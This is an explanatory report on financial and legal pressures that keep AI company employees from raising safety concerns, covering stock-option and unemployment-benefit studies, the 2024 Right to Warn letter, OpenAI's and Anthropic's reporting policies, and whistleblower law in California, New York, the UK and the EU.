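Many staff have criticised the AI industry, and sometimes their own employer, without losing their jobs. Evan Hubinger was leading a team at Anthropic when he backed Coxon's warning, and his support made it far more explosive, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that week that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

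The July petition for ways to slow automated AI development had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, when akrolsmir (2026) copied its public list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. That leaves 18 for all other companies combined, including xAI.

These signatures are a poor measure of dissent, because company leaders signed too. Even so, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, withheld their names. They may have feared their managers or strangers online, or they may just be private people. The list doesn't show which, but it suggests that some staff saw a risk in putting their names even to a statement that senior colleagues had endorsed.

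Four of the named signatories have since left in the disputes described earlier. Coxon, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch resigned, and OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang. Hundreds of others signed the petition without any reported consequence, so it is unlikely that OpenAI dismissed Wang for signing it.

The target of the criticism seems to have mattered more than its harshness. People who kept their jobs mostly gave general opinions or objected to policies that were already public, while those who lost them had often challenged something specific. For example, Aschenbrenner criticised OpenAI's security, Beiermeister opposed a planned product, and Kim says he wanted safety measures for Grok.

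Retaliation would produce this pattern, because specific criticism can delay a launch or embarrass a manager. Honest enforcement of confidentiality rules would produce it too, because specific criticism is more likely to involve confidential material. The pattern is also based on about a dozen people whose cases happened to reach the press.

Rank probably matters too, since researchers seem to have more influence over OpenAI than its recruiters do. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington.

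### Stock options at firms that misreported their accounts

The best-known study of whether equity buys silence concerns accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary staff more stock options, and whether those options keep the staff quiet. An employee who knows that the profits are false can expect the share price to fall when the truth comes out, and the more options they hold, the more money they stand to lose.

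The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits that alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They found 784 cases at 663 firms, covering 1,243 years of alleged violations, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). For comparison they used all the other firms in a large database of executive pay. Posner (2016) gives the averages:

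| Group | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Accused firms, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Accused firms, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Accused firms, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Firms with no alleged violation | 1.62% |
| Accused firms where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Accused firms where nobody did | 2.44% |

Accused firms increased their option grants by about 15% during the violation, close to the 14% that Fortune (2017) reported, and cut them once the violation was public. Firms without a whistleblower had granted 78% more than firms with one. Their employees also held more options in total, worth 6.14% of the company's shares compared with 3.47%. The overall average of 2.49% is higher than the figures in both of the last two rows of the table, so those rows must come from a slightly different sample.

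The gap between 1.37% and 2.44% fits the theory that options discourage whistleblowing, but it has other possible explanations, such as differences between industries. Fast-growing technology companies of the late 1990s paid staff heavily in options, and shareholders sued many of them when their shares collapsed. The whistleblowing cases included lawsuits brought on the government's behalf, which tend to involve contractors in fields such as defence and health care. If those contractors grant fewer options anyway, that explains part of the gap. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but rarely remove it.

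Call and colleagues described their own evidence as "circumstantial" because they could not observe why any employee spoke or stayed silent. A published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, went further and found the evidence puzzling in several respects. Rajgopal, who co-wrote the study, attributed the silence of staff during the Wells Fargo scandal to fear of losing their jobs rather than to stock options.

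Options may also change how people work. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies did more to manage their reported earnings when ordinary staff received more options. They did this through real business decisions, such as putting off spending, rather than through accounting entries. The link was weaker where monitoring was intense. At an AI company, a researcher might similarly run fewer tests to keep a launch on schedule. That researcher would have nothing to confess and might sincerely think the tests were unnecessary.

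### What happens when dismissal costs less

Companies choose how many options to grant, so it is hard to tell whether the options caused the silence. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) avoided this problem by studying unemployment benefits, which are set by US states, not employers. Losing a job hurts less financially when benefits are higher, so if fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, more should complain when benefits rise.

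After large increases in benefits, workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated at firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

A seminar version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that fully protected whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9%. By that estimate, fear of losing their jobs stops people from making about 27 of every 100 complaints they would otherwise make. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any real change in benefits, so it is much less certain than the finding that complaints rose.

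*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2021) studies a change in the other direction, North Carolina's halving of its unemployment benefits after the 2008 financial crisis. Sexual harassment charges there became more than 30% more selective, meaning a larger share of the charges filed had merit, probably because people with weaker or less certain cases had stopped filing. The share with merit also rose when unemployment did, and rose more in industries that employed more men.

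Unemployment benefits would hardly influence an AI researcher. California has long paid at most $450 a week for up to 26 weeks. That total of $11,700 is about 2% of the hypothetical engineer's annual pay of $557,000. But the same reasoning applies to equity. The engineer has about $1.39 million in unvested equity after three years. If the engineer thinks criticism has a 2% chance of leading to dismissal, the expected loss of equity is about $28,000. If some colleagues then lose their jobs and the engineer raises that estimate to 10%, the expected loss rises to $139,000, even though the engineer's pay and contract haven't changed.

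### What interviews show about NDAs

*Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, looks at contracts rather than pay. It draws on documents and interviews with officials at four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. In it, "NDA" also covers non-disparagement agreements.

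Most of the specialists said NDAs deter people from reporting when they are too broad or do not say which reports they allow. Two added that the cost of a lawyer could also put people off, so an employee may never find out that an NDA is unenforceable.

Because GAO chose the organisations for their experience, its findings show how NDAs can silence people but not how often they do. Organisations that help whistleblowers mostly meet people who are worried, and would seldom meet someone who ignored their NDA and reported the problem.

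Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices fraud and unfair competition, had more direct evidence. Some people told the officials that an NDA prevented them from talking to the agency, and some refused to cooperate or limited what they said because of one. Others talked only after notifying the company under investigation, as their NDAs required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement had a similar notice requirement for people whom an agency or court ordered to speak.

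One specialist told GAO that being shut out of a whole field can do more harm than retaliation by a single employer. Fear of being shut out is likely to be stronger in AI, where only a few companies build the most advanced models and their senior staff often know one another.

### From accounting fraud to AI risk

The companies that Call and colleagues studied were publicly traded, so their staff could sell vested shares without the employer's help. The study therefore covers the milder pressures on AI staff, which are the loss of unvested equity and the wish to see their own shares rise. The researchers did not test clawbacks or exclusion from tender offers. If ordinary options can discourage whistleblowing, it seems safe to infer, even without a study, that directly threatening most of what a family owns would discourage it more strongly.

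Employee equity is also larger in AI. At the firms where nobody blew the whistle, ordinary staff held options on an average of 6.14% of the shares. When Anthropic listed, its employees' options and other equity were worth well over 10% of the company.

But a warning about AI may not hurt the share price the way exposing a fraud does. An accountant who finds invented revenue knows that it is illegal and that investors will sell when they hear of it, while an AI researcher who believes a model is dangerous often doesn't know whether it breaks any law or whether investors would sell. Coxon and Hubinger said in September 2026 that AI might kill everyone, and ten weeks later investors paid more for Anthropic than they had in May. So equity may do little to discourage general talk of catastrophe.

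Hiding a specific failure is much closer to fraud. A researcher who knows that the company concealed failed safety tests from its customers can expect disclosure to bring lawsuits and lower the share price. Outsiders most need this kind of disclosure and have seen it least often, and it is where the research on stock options is most relevant.

Uncertainty probably makes insiders more likely to stay quiet. When speaking out became more costly in North Carolina, people with less certain cases seem to have stopped first. Nearly every warning about a future AI disaster is uncertain, since nobody can prove in advance that a model will cause one. The law also protects such warnings less than reports of fraud.

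On the other hand, a person who thinks that AI could kill their children has a reason to speak that an accountant does not. But one disclosure may barely reduce the danger, while the person who makes it bears the full burden.

### Surveys of AI staff

Researchers could use a good anonymous survey to ask people directly whether they have kept quiet, and why. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running one with Coventry University. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns, and is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI plans to publish a report.

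The results will need careful reading, because respondents do not have to name their employer and AIWI verifies that they are insiders partly through questions only an insider should be able to answer. People with a grievance are also more likely to spend fifteen minutes on such a survey. Some insiders may avoid it for fear that their employer is watching, though AIWI offers a code for switching to a private device.

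Earlier evidence consists mostly of private conversations. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government, for which the firm Gladstone AI had collected concerns from staff at leading AI companies. One employee described what the report called a "lax approach to safety". The report named neither the people nor their companies, so it shows that some staff were worried but not how many. Gantt, a law student writing about whistleblower law, also mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many staff at DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic expressed worry, but gives no figures.

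A University of Manchester study of AI engineers suggests that money is only part of the explanation. It found that engineers recognise ethical risks but that workplace culture stops them from acting. Its recommendations cover who is responsible for a problem, how staff raise it, and whether anyone rewards careful testing. An engineer in such a workplace might say nothing even with no equity at stake, because no one is responsible for raising the problem. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this.

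Other staff may be quiet because they are not especially worried. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% of 3,718 AI researchers named existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, when asked what worried them most. A larger group worried about controlling future systems. The share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. It should be lower in industry if company pay were changing what researchers believe.

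That is useful but weak evidence against the idea that money shapes belief. Only about 110 people gave the answer, too few for a precise comparison. Most industry researchers also don't hold the kind of equity that OpenAI and Anthropic grant. And someone can consider extinction a serious risk while worrying more about something else.

### The people missing from the record

Kokotajlo, Coxon and Wynn-Williams are known because they spoke publicly. If a company had silenced someone just as well informed, that person would not be in the table above. A list of public critics therefore makes financial pressure look weaker than it is, since everyone on it overcame that pressure.

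Even large studies have this problem. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos traced the careers and finances of up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for defrauding the US government. The data therefore leave out people who expected worse consequences and kept quiet.

Employees who stay silent may, however, simply disagree with the critics, and outsiders can't tell them apart from those who are afraid to speak. Two AI companies could each have 1,000 staff and 20 public critics. At one, another 300 people might agree with the critics but keep quiet because they fear for their equity. At the other, the remaining 980 might think the critics are wrong.

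AIWI identified sixteen cases in twelve months in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. These people were willing to break their employer's rules but not to be identified, as one would expect if they feared losing a job or equity. AIWI also followed six whistleblowers who gave their names. Three founded organisations, one still works for the company they criticised, and one won a legal case but cannot find work. Six people are too few to estimate how common each outcome is, but the last one may discourage other insiders from speaking publicly.

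A better way to tell fear from agreement is to see whether more people speak up when financial pressure eases, as Heese and Pérez-Cavazos did with unemployment benefits. OpenAI eased that pressure in May 2024, when it released most former staff from their non-disparagement promises. If those promises had been holding back hundreds of critics, much more public criticism should have followed. Some former staff spoke out that summer, but nobody has published a count, and most of those released seem to have said little in public. They may have had no complaint, or they may still have been worried about confidentiality or their next job.

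Neel Nanda's mild criticism of Anthropic after his release suggests that some of the silence companies bought may have covered opinions rather than secrets.

The lock-up on staff shares after Anthropic's listing ends during 2027, which will provide another test of whether equity keeps people quiet. If it has, more staff should criticise the company after they have sold. Researchers would have to follow the people who resign as well as those who stay, because an engineer with several million dollars may prefer to leave without saying anything.

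## The Right to Warn letter and the policies companies adopted

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI withdrew its threat to vested equity, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to accept four principles that would let staff warn the public about AI's dangers without being punished. No leading AI company is known to have adopted all four.

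Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda, who had moved from Anthropic to DeepMind, was the only person to sign by name while working at one of the companies. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements allowed staff to complain only to the company that might be at fault. The signatories thought there was little help in ordinary whistleblower laws, which focus on illegal conduct, because many of the dangers involved nothing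 illegal. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI later ran into the same difficulty.

### The four principles in practice

The first principle forbids a company to make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risks, or to respond to such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Hindering covers more than cancelling, so a company that let critics keep their shares but excluded them from tender offers would violate the principle. A company would also violate it by offering severance in return for silence about safety. The principle does not protect unvested equity. It also covers only criticism about risk, so it would have given little protection to much of Sarah Wynn-Williams's book.

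Under the letter's second principle, a company would give current and former staff a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that staff would not have to take the company's word that it can't identify them, so an outsider would need to run or inspect the system. Three recipients are useful because a board might bury a report that a regulator would act on, and an expert might understand a report that a regulator would not. The letter did not name a suitable independent organisation. Software also can't guarantee anonymity in a small team, because if only six people have seen a test result, managers who hear about the leak can narrow the source to those six.

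The third principle asks for a culture of open criticism. Staff could raise concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, defines a trade secret as information about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. He takes confidential information to mean anything the company has not made public, which includes trade secrets but also internal discussions and details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage.

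The fourth principle goes furthest, because a company would promise not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but they wanted to stay free to go public until then.

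The hypothetical engineer who knew that a new model had failed four of its nine safety tests shows how the principles fit together:

| What the engineer wants to publish | What the principles would allow |
|---|---|
| "This company releases its models too fast" | Say it at any time |
| The model failed four of nine safety tests | Report it through the anonymous process first, if there is an adequate one, and publish if that fails |
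| How the company trained the model | Normally nothing, because this is a trade secret |

The signatories left some hard cases open. Saunders counts trade secrets as confidential information, so on his reading the fourth principle might protect someone who published a trade secret as a last resort. The letter also sets no deadline for a process to work and names nobody to decide whether it has failed. If the engineer reports the test results on a Monday and the company plans to release the model that Friday, the engineer may conclude by Thursday that the process has failed, while the company thinks it has barely started.

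### The companies' replies and the missing allegations

OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google declined to comment. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which it says it introduced in April 2024. The hotline met part of the letter's second principle, but it sent reports only to the company, not to a regulator or an independent expert. Anthropic had quietly begun to remove its non-disparagement terms three days before the letter appeared.

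Critics often complained that the signatories had revealed very little. The technology newsletter Platformer headlined its report "What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?" The letter did not identify a dangerous product, a broken rule or a manager who had ignored a warning, so readers had to trust that people inside the companies knew things the public should hear.

The signatories could fairly answer that they were asking for permission to give that kind of detail. Most were presumably still bound by confidentiality agreements, and the four at OpenAI could have lost their jobs. But this answers only part of the complaint, because a confidentiality agreement would not have stopped them from describing in general terms how managers responded to concerns, or from taking details to a regulator.

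At least one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a specific example. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India, using an unreleased OpenAI model, without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. The confirmed lapse suggests that the letter's vagueness came partly from caution, though it is not evidence of a looming catastrophe.

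### What the companies have put in writing

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its rules for raising concerns. Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published theirs by late January 2026, and the table's entries for those three companies are as of that date.

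| Company | Is the policy public? | Who receives reports about AI safety | Former staff and contractors | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance team, which can pass them to a board committee | Contractors covered; former staff only where EU law requires it | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | In part | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Research partners and outside evaluators seem to be covered; former staff unclear | No mention reported |
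| Google DeepMind | No | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Meta | No | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| xAI | No | Not public | xAI says the policy applies only to its employees | Not public |

These policies are internal documents, so each company can presumably change its own without anyone else's approval, except where a law sets a minimum. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. That revision mostly helped staff, but OpenAI could cut the policy back in the same way.

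### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

Under its current policy, OpenAI (2026) prefers staff to discuss safety concerns with colleagues in the normal course of work. If that doesn't resolve the matter, or they feel uncomfortable doing so, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, where they can stay anonymous. Compliance then consults subject experts and may conclude that suitable people have already made the decision, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

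OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. In a misconduct case, an investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. The review aims to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

So if the engineer reported the failed tests, Compliance could reply that senior managers had seen the results and chosen to release the model anyway. That may be sensible, since safety researchers often disagree and a company can't reopen every decision. But it does little for staff whose managers know about a problem but underestimate it. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face hack had already told people with the power to act.

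AIWI also found that the policy gives staff no way to appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee if they disagree with Compliance. The policy doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing how many reports it receives or their outcomes. AIWI still judged it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier AI company. The revision at least partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

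One improvement was to give Compliance the central role in handling reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier arrangement, in which reports went through the legal team that would also have to defend the company. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives.

### What OpenAI's policy allows outside the company

OpenAI's policy lets staff report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. This is a clear improvement on the notice requirement in the 2024 exit agreement. The policy names several regulators, along with Congress and the California Attorney General.

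The list of outside authorities does not include journalists or independent safety organisations such as METR, and OpenAI counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. An engineer who gave the failed test results to a newspaper after Compliance dismissed the concern would break the policy, even though the letter's fourth principle was written for that situation.

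Staff in the European Union may have stronger protection. In an appendix, OpenAI acknowledges that EU law can protect public disclosure if an earlier report did not lead to proper action, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. These conditions are close to what Hilton and colleagues asked for. An engineer in Dublin might therefore be protected for a disclosure that could lose a colleague in San Francisco their job, if EU rules cover the subject.

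The policy also bears on the firing of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026. Its examples of misconduct include mishandling restricted data and using "non-approved communication channels". OpenAI could cite either against people who used disappearing Signal messages to discuss an investigation, so it had a relevant written rule nine months before it fired them. But the policy doesn't specify who can approve sharing information with an outside evaluator, the guidance the three researchers said they lacked.

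### Equity and former staff

In the policy, OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action taken against someone for using their rights under it, or meant to discourage people from raising concerns. Examples include dismissal, demotion and isolation. The definition is broad enough to include blocking a share sale, but OpenAI never mentions equity in the main text.

OpenAI's policy also applies to "OpenAI Personnel", meaning employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to the company. Former staff appear only in the EU appendix. Yet OpenAI's threats in 2024 were aimed at people who were leaving, and it had the most control over their money after they left. A researcher who resigned from the San Francisco office today and criticised the company a month later would have to rely on OpenAI's separate promises about vested equity, not on this policy. The Right to Warn letter's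 first two principles cover both current and former employees, or at least the vested benefits that former employees hold.

AIWI points out that an internal policy does not normally create rights a court will enforce unless the policy says so. OpenAI's policy does not. An employee punished for raising a concern might therefore have to show that OpenAI broke a law, not just its own policy.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

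Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic has not released. Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX.

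Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Both are co-founders with large stakes in the company. They know the technology and can get things changed, but neither is independent in the way the letter's second principle requires. An employee worried that the company is taking risks for commercial reasons would be reporting to someone who stands to gain if it does well.

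Another problem is that Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy covers only what the policy requires, which Anthropic can change. OpenAI staff, by contrast, can report any good-faith concern that a product might cause harm, even if nobody has broken a rule. An Anthropic employee who believed in January 2026 that the company could no longer control its models' risks could have reported a breach of its pledge to stop developing them, but the company had dropped that pledge by March.

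Anthropic's written commitment on non-disparagement comes close to the letter's first principle. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people, including former employees, from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promised that staff could reveal any such clause they had signed. Both promises address complaints about its old severance agreements.

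AIWI also welcomed Anthropic's commitment to monitor compliance with the reporting policy through internal and external reviews, and described this commitment as a first for a leading AI company. Anthropic had not said what it would measure.

### The campaign for published policies

AIWI started its Publish Your Policies campaign at a whistleblowing event in Washington in July 2025. According to *Call on AI Companies*, the post that announced the campaign, OpenAI was the only one of the six targeted companies that had published any policies at that point. More than 35 signatories have joined, including former AI staff and legal scholars.

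AIWI's *AI Companies* sorts the companies into three levels. At level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy and a contact address. At level 1 it publishes the policy, and at level 2 it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation, and people who left after making a report. All six companies had reached level 0 and none had reached level 2. After Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025, AIWI counted Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral as having published no policy or only fragments of one.

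These levels measure how open a company is about its policy, not how good the policy is, so Google could have an excellent unpublished one. But if a policy is secret, job candidates can't get a lawyer's opinion on it before joining, and outsiders can't check whether the company follows it. AIWI notes that publishing a policy gives away no trade secrets, and that in a study of 70 Dutch firms, 54% also published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

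xAI has given a reason for its secrecy. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of answers to a non-profit's questions about safety practices, the company explained that its policy "Only applies to xAI employees". That explains why outsiders can't use the policy but not why they shouldn't read it. Taken literally, it would also exclude contractors and former staff. One company, which has not been named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, The Information reported.

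Published policies would help only if staff were willing to use them. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took the training on how to report. AIWI has not said how many people it interviewed, so it is unclear from these accounts how common the problem is.

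Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission give some support to the fear that reporting internally leads to retaliation. According to AIWI, they show that about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, compared with 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. Treating the two groups as one would imply that people who reported internally first were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't, but the groups are different, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower. A higher risk for internal reporters makes sense, because a company can't easily punish an anonymous informant it has never heard from. AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally, even at a company with a published policy.

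### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord with President Trump. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its four commitments as internal controls on models, a dedicated team to manage those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. None of the four concerns disclosures by staff.

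In early December the White House added deadlines, all listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027. None of the deadlines concerns staff disclosures either, and the pledges remain voluntary.

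The accord could still help internal critics if the companies let staff take concerns to the people it puts in place. An independent board committee could receive anonymous reports directly, and an auditor with enough expertise could serve as the independent organisation that the Right to Warn signatories wanted. The companies would have to add those arrangements themselves and promise not to punish employees who give the auditor information the company would prefer to withhold.

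## Laws on disclosures by AI company staff

The White House accord and the companies' own policies give staff few legally enforceable rights, so employees punished for giving a warning have to rely on the law. American law mostly protects private-sector staff only when they report lawbreaking, as the Right to Warn signatories complained. California and New York have closed part of this gap, and the UK and the EU offer broader protection. A federal bill that would help staff across the US had not passed by early December 2026.

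### Dangers that break no law

Suppose an evaluator testing a new model at an AI company finds that it will break into hospital computer systems if the user words the request cleverly. A single attack might cost $50 million and endanger a handful of patients. Managers add safeguards that the evaluator can easily get around, then release the model.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a similar case and concludes that it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute to use after a disaster, but the evaluator needs to know beforehand whether it is safe to speak.

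The US has no general whistleblower law for private companies, and no federal one specifically for AI staff. Congress has instead protected staff one industry at a time, including nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Some of these laws cover reports of dangers as well as crimes, such as railway workers' reports of hazardous safety conditions.

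AI company staff can sometimes use laws written for other purposes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It now covers staff at Anthropic and at SpaceX, the owner of xAI. It could help the evaluator if the company had lied to investors about the hospital tests, but not if the model was merely dangerous. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

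### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI staff who report dangers that don't break any law. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

The protection excludes contractors and outside auditors, and covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Gantt notes that it is unclear who fits this description. It probably includes the hypothetical evaluator but not a researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic.

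The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Gantt points out that a report about chatbots contributing to users' psychotic episodes would probably not qualify, because even if a chatbot harmed thousands of people, it would do so in separate incidents.

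Covered employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. They can also report a breach of SB 53. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. An employee who sues can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and can recover legal fees if they win. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update.

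*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is a reasonable description of what most employees outside safety roles got, but it is unfair to the law as it applies to safety staff, who have real protection if the danger is big enough.

SB 53 may help those other employees indirectly. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its own framework also breaks state law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which Devin Kim is relying on against xAI, protects any employee who reports a breach of state law to a government agency. A researcher outside the safety team could therefore report that the company had skipped a test it had publicly promised to run, though the company can make such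 reports less likely by promising less in its framework.

SB 497 also added a 90-day presumption of retaliation to Section 1102.5, which a company must rebut by giving a legitimate reason. The presumption helps most when an employee has no document showing why managers acted. SB 53 does not include it, so it would not cover an evaluator who reported a catastrophic but lawful danger.

### New York

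New York gives private-sector staff wider protection. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees who report any activity they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it breaks a law. The section sets no minimum number of deaths that the danger could cause. Since 2022 it has also covered former employees and many individual contractors.

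Staff can report to a supervisor or to a public body, such as a regulator, law enforcement agency or legislature. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body unless, for example, the danger is imminent or they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence. Courts can order the company to reinstate staff and compensate them for lost pay, and can add punitive damages if it acted maliciously.

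An evaluator in New York could thus report the hospital danger with fairly clear protection, while a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, might have none.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers in every industry, including those at Google DeepMind in London. It covers information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or one of a few other kinds of wrongdoing. A danger to health or safety counts even if it is lawful and affects only a single patient.

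The Act makes it easiest for workers to report to their employer. They can also report to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list, if the subject is within that regulator's remit and the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true. Britain has mostly left AI to its existing regulators, so an evaluator may struggle to find one responsible for a model that could attack hospitals.

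Workers must meet stricter conditions to take a concern to a newspaper. They must not act for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally, they must also have raised the matter with their employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up if they do. An exceptionally serious danger can justify going straight to a newspaper.

The Act's limit on gagging terms protects DeepMind's staff only when they disclose information, such as "The model failed four of nine safety tests." An opinion such as "Google releases its models too fast" is probably unprotected on its own.

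A worker dismissed mainly for a protected disclosure can win uncapped compensation, even if they had only just joined. They can also ask an employment tribunal to order that their pay continue until the case is decided, but they must apply within seven days of losing the job.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive sets minimum rules that each member country writes into its own law. It covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, job applicants and former employees.

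The directive applies only to breaches of listed areas of EU law, but since August 2026 those areas have included the AI Act, which makes more dangers illegal than American law does. Companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. A release that breaks no clear rule in California may therefore breach the AI Act. To be protected, an evaluator who reports the release needs only reasonable grounds to believe it is a breach.

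Staff can report directly to an authority without telling the company. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has a reporting channel that Gitau and colleagues call the world's first specifically for AI. OpenAI already acknowledges in its policy that EU law can protect staff who go public after a report fails to prompt action. The directive first gives an authority three months to act, or six in some cases.

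If the company then punishes the person who made the report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. This protection is stronger than California's presumption because it has no 90-day limit. Someone in San Francisco can also send a report to the AI Office, but would normally have to rely on American law if the company dismissed them for it.

### Penalties for silencing, and rewards for speaking

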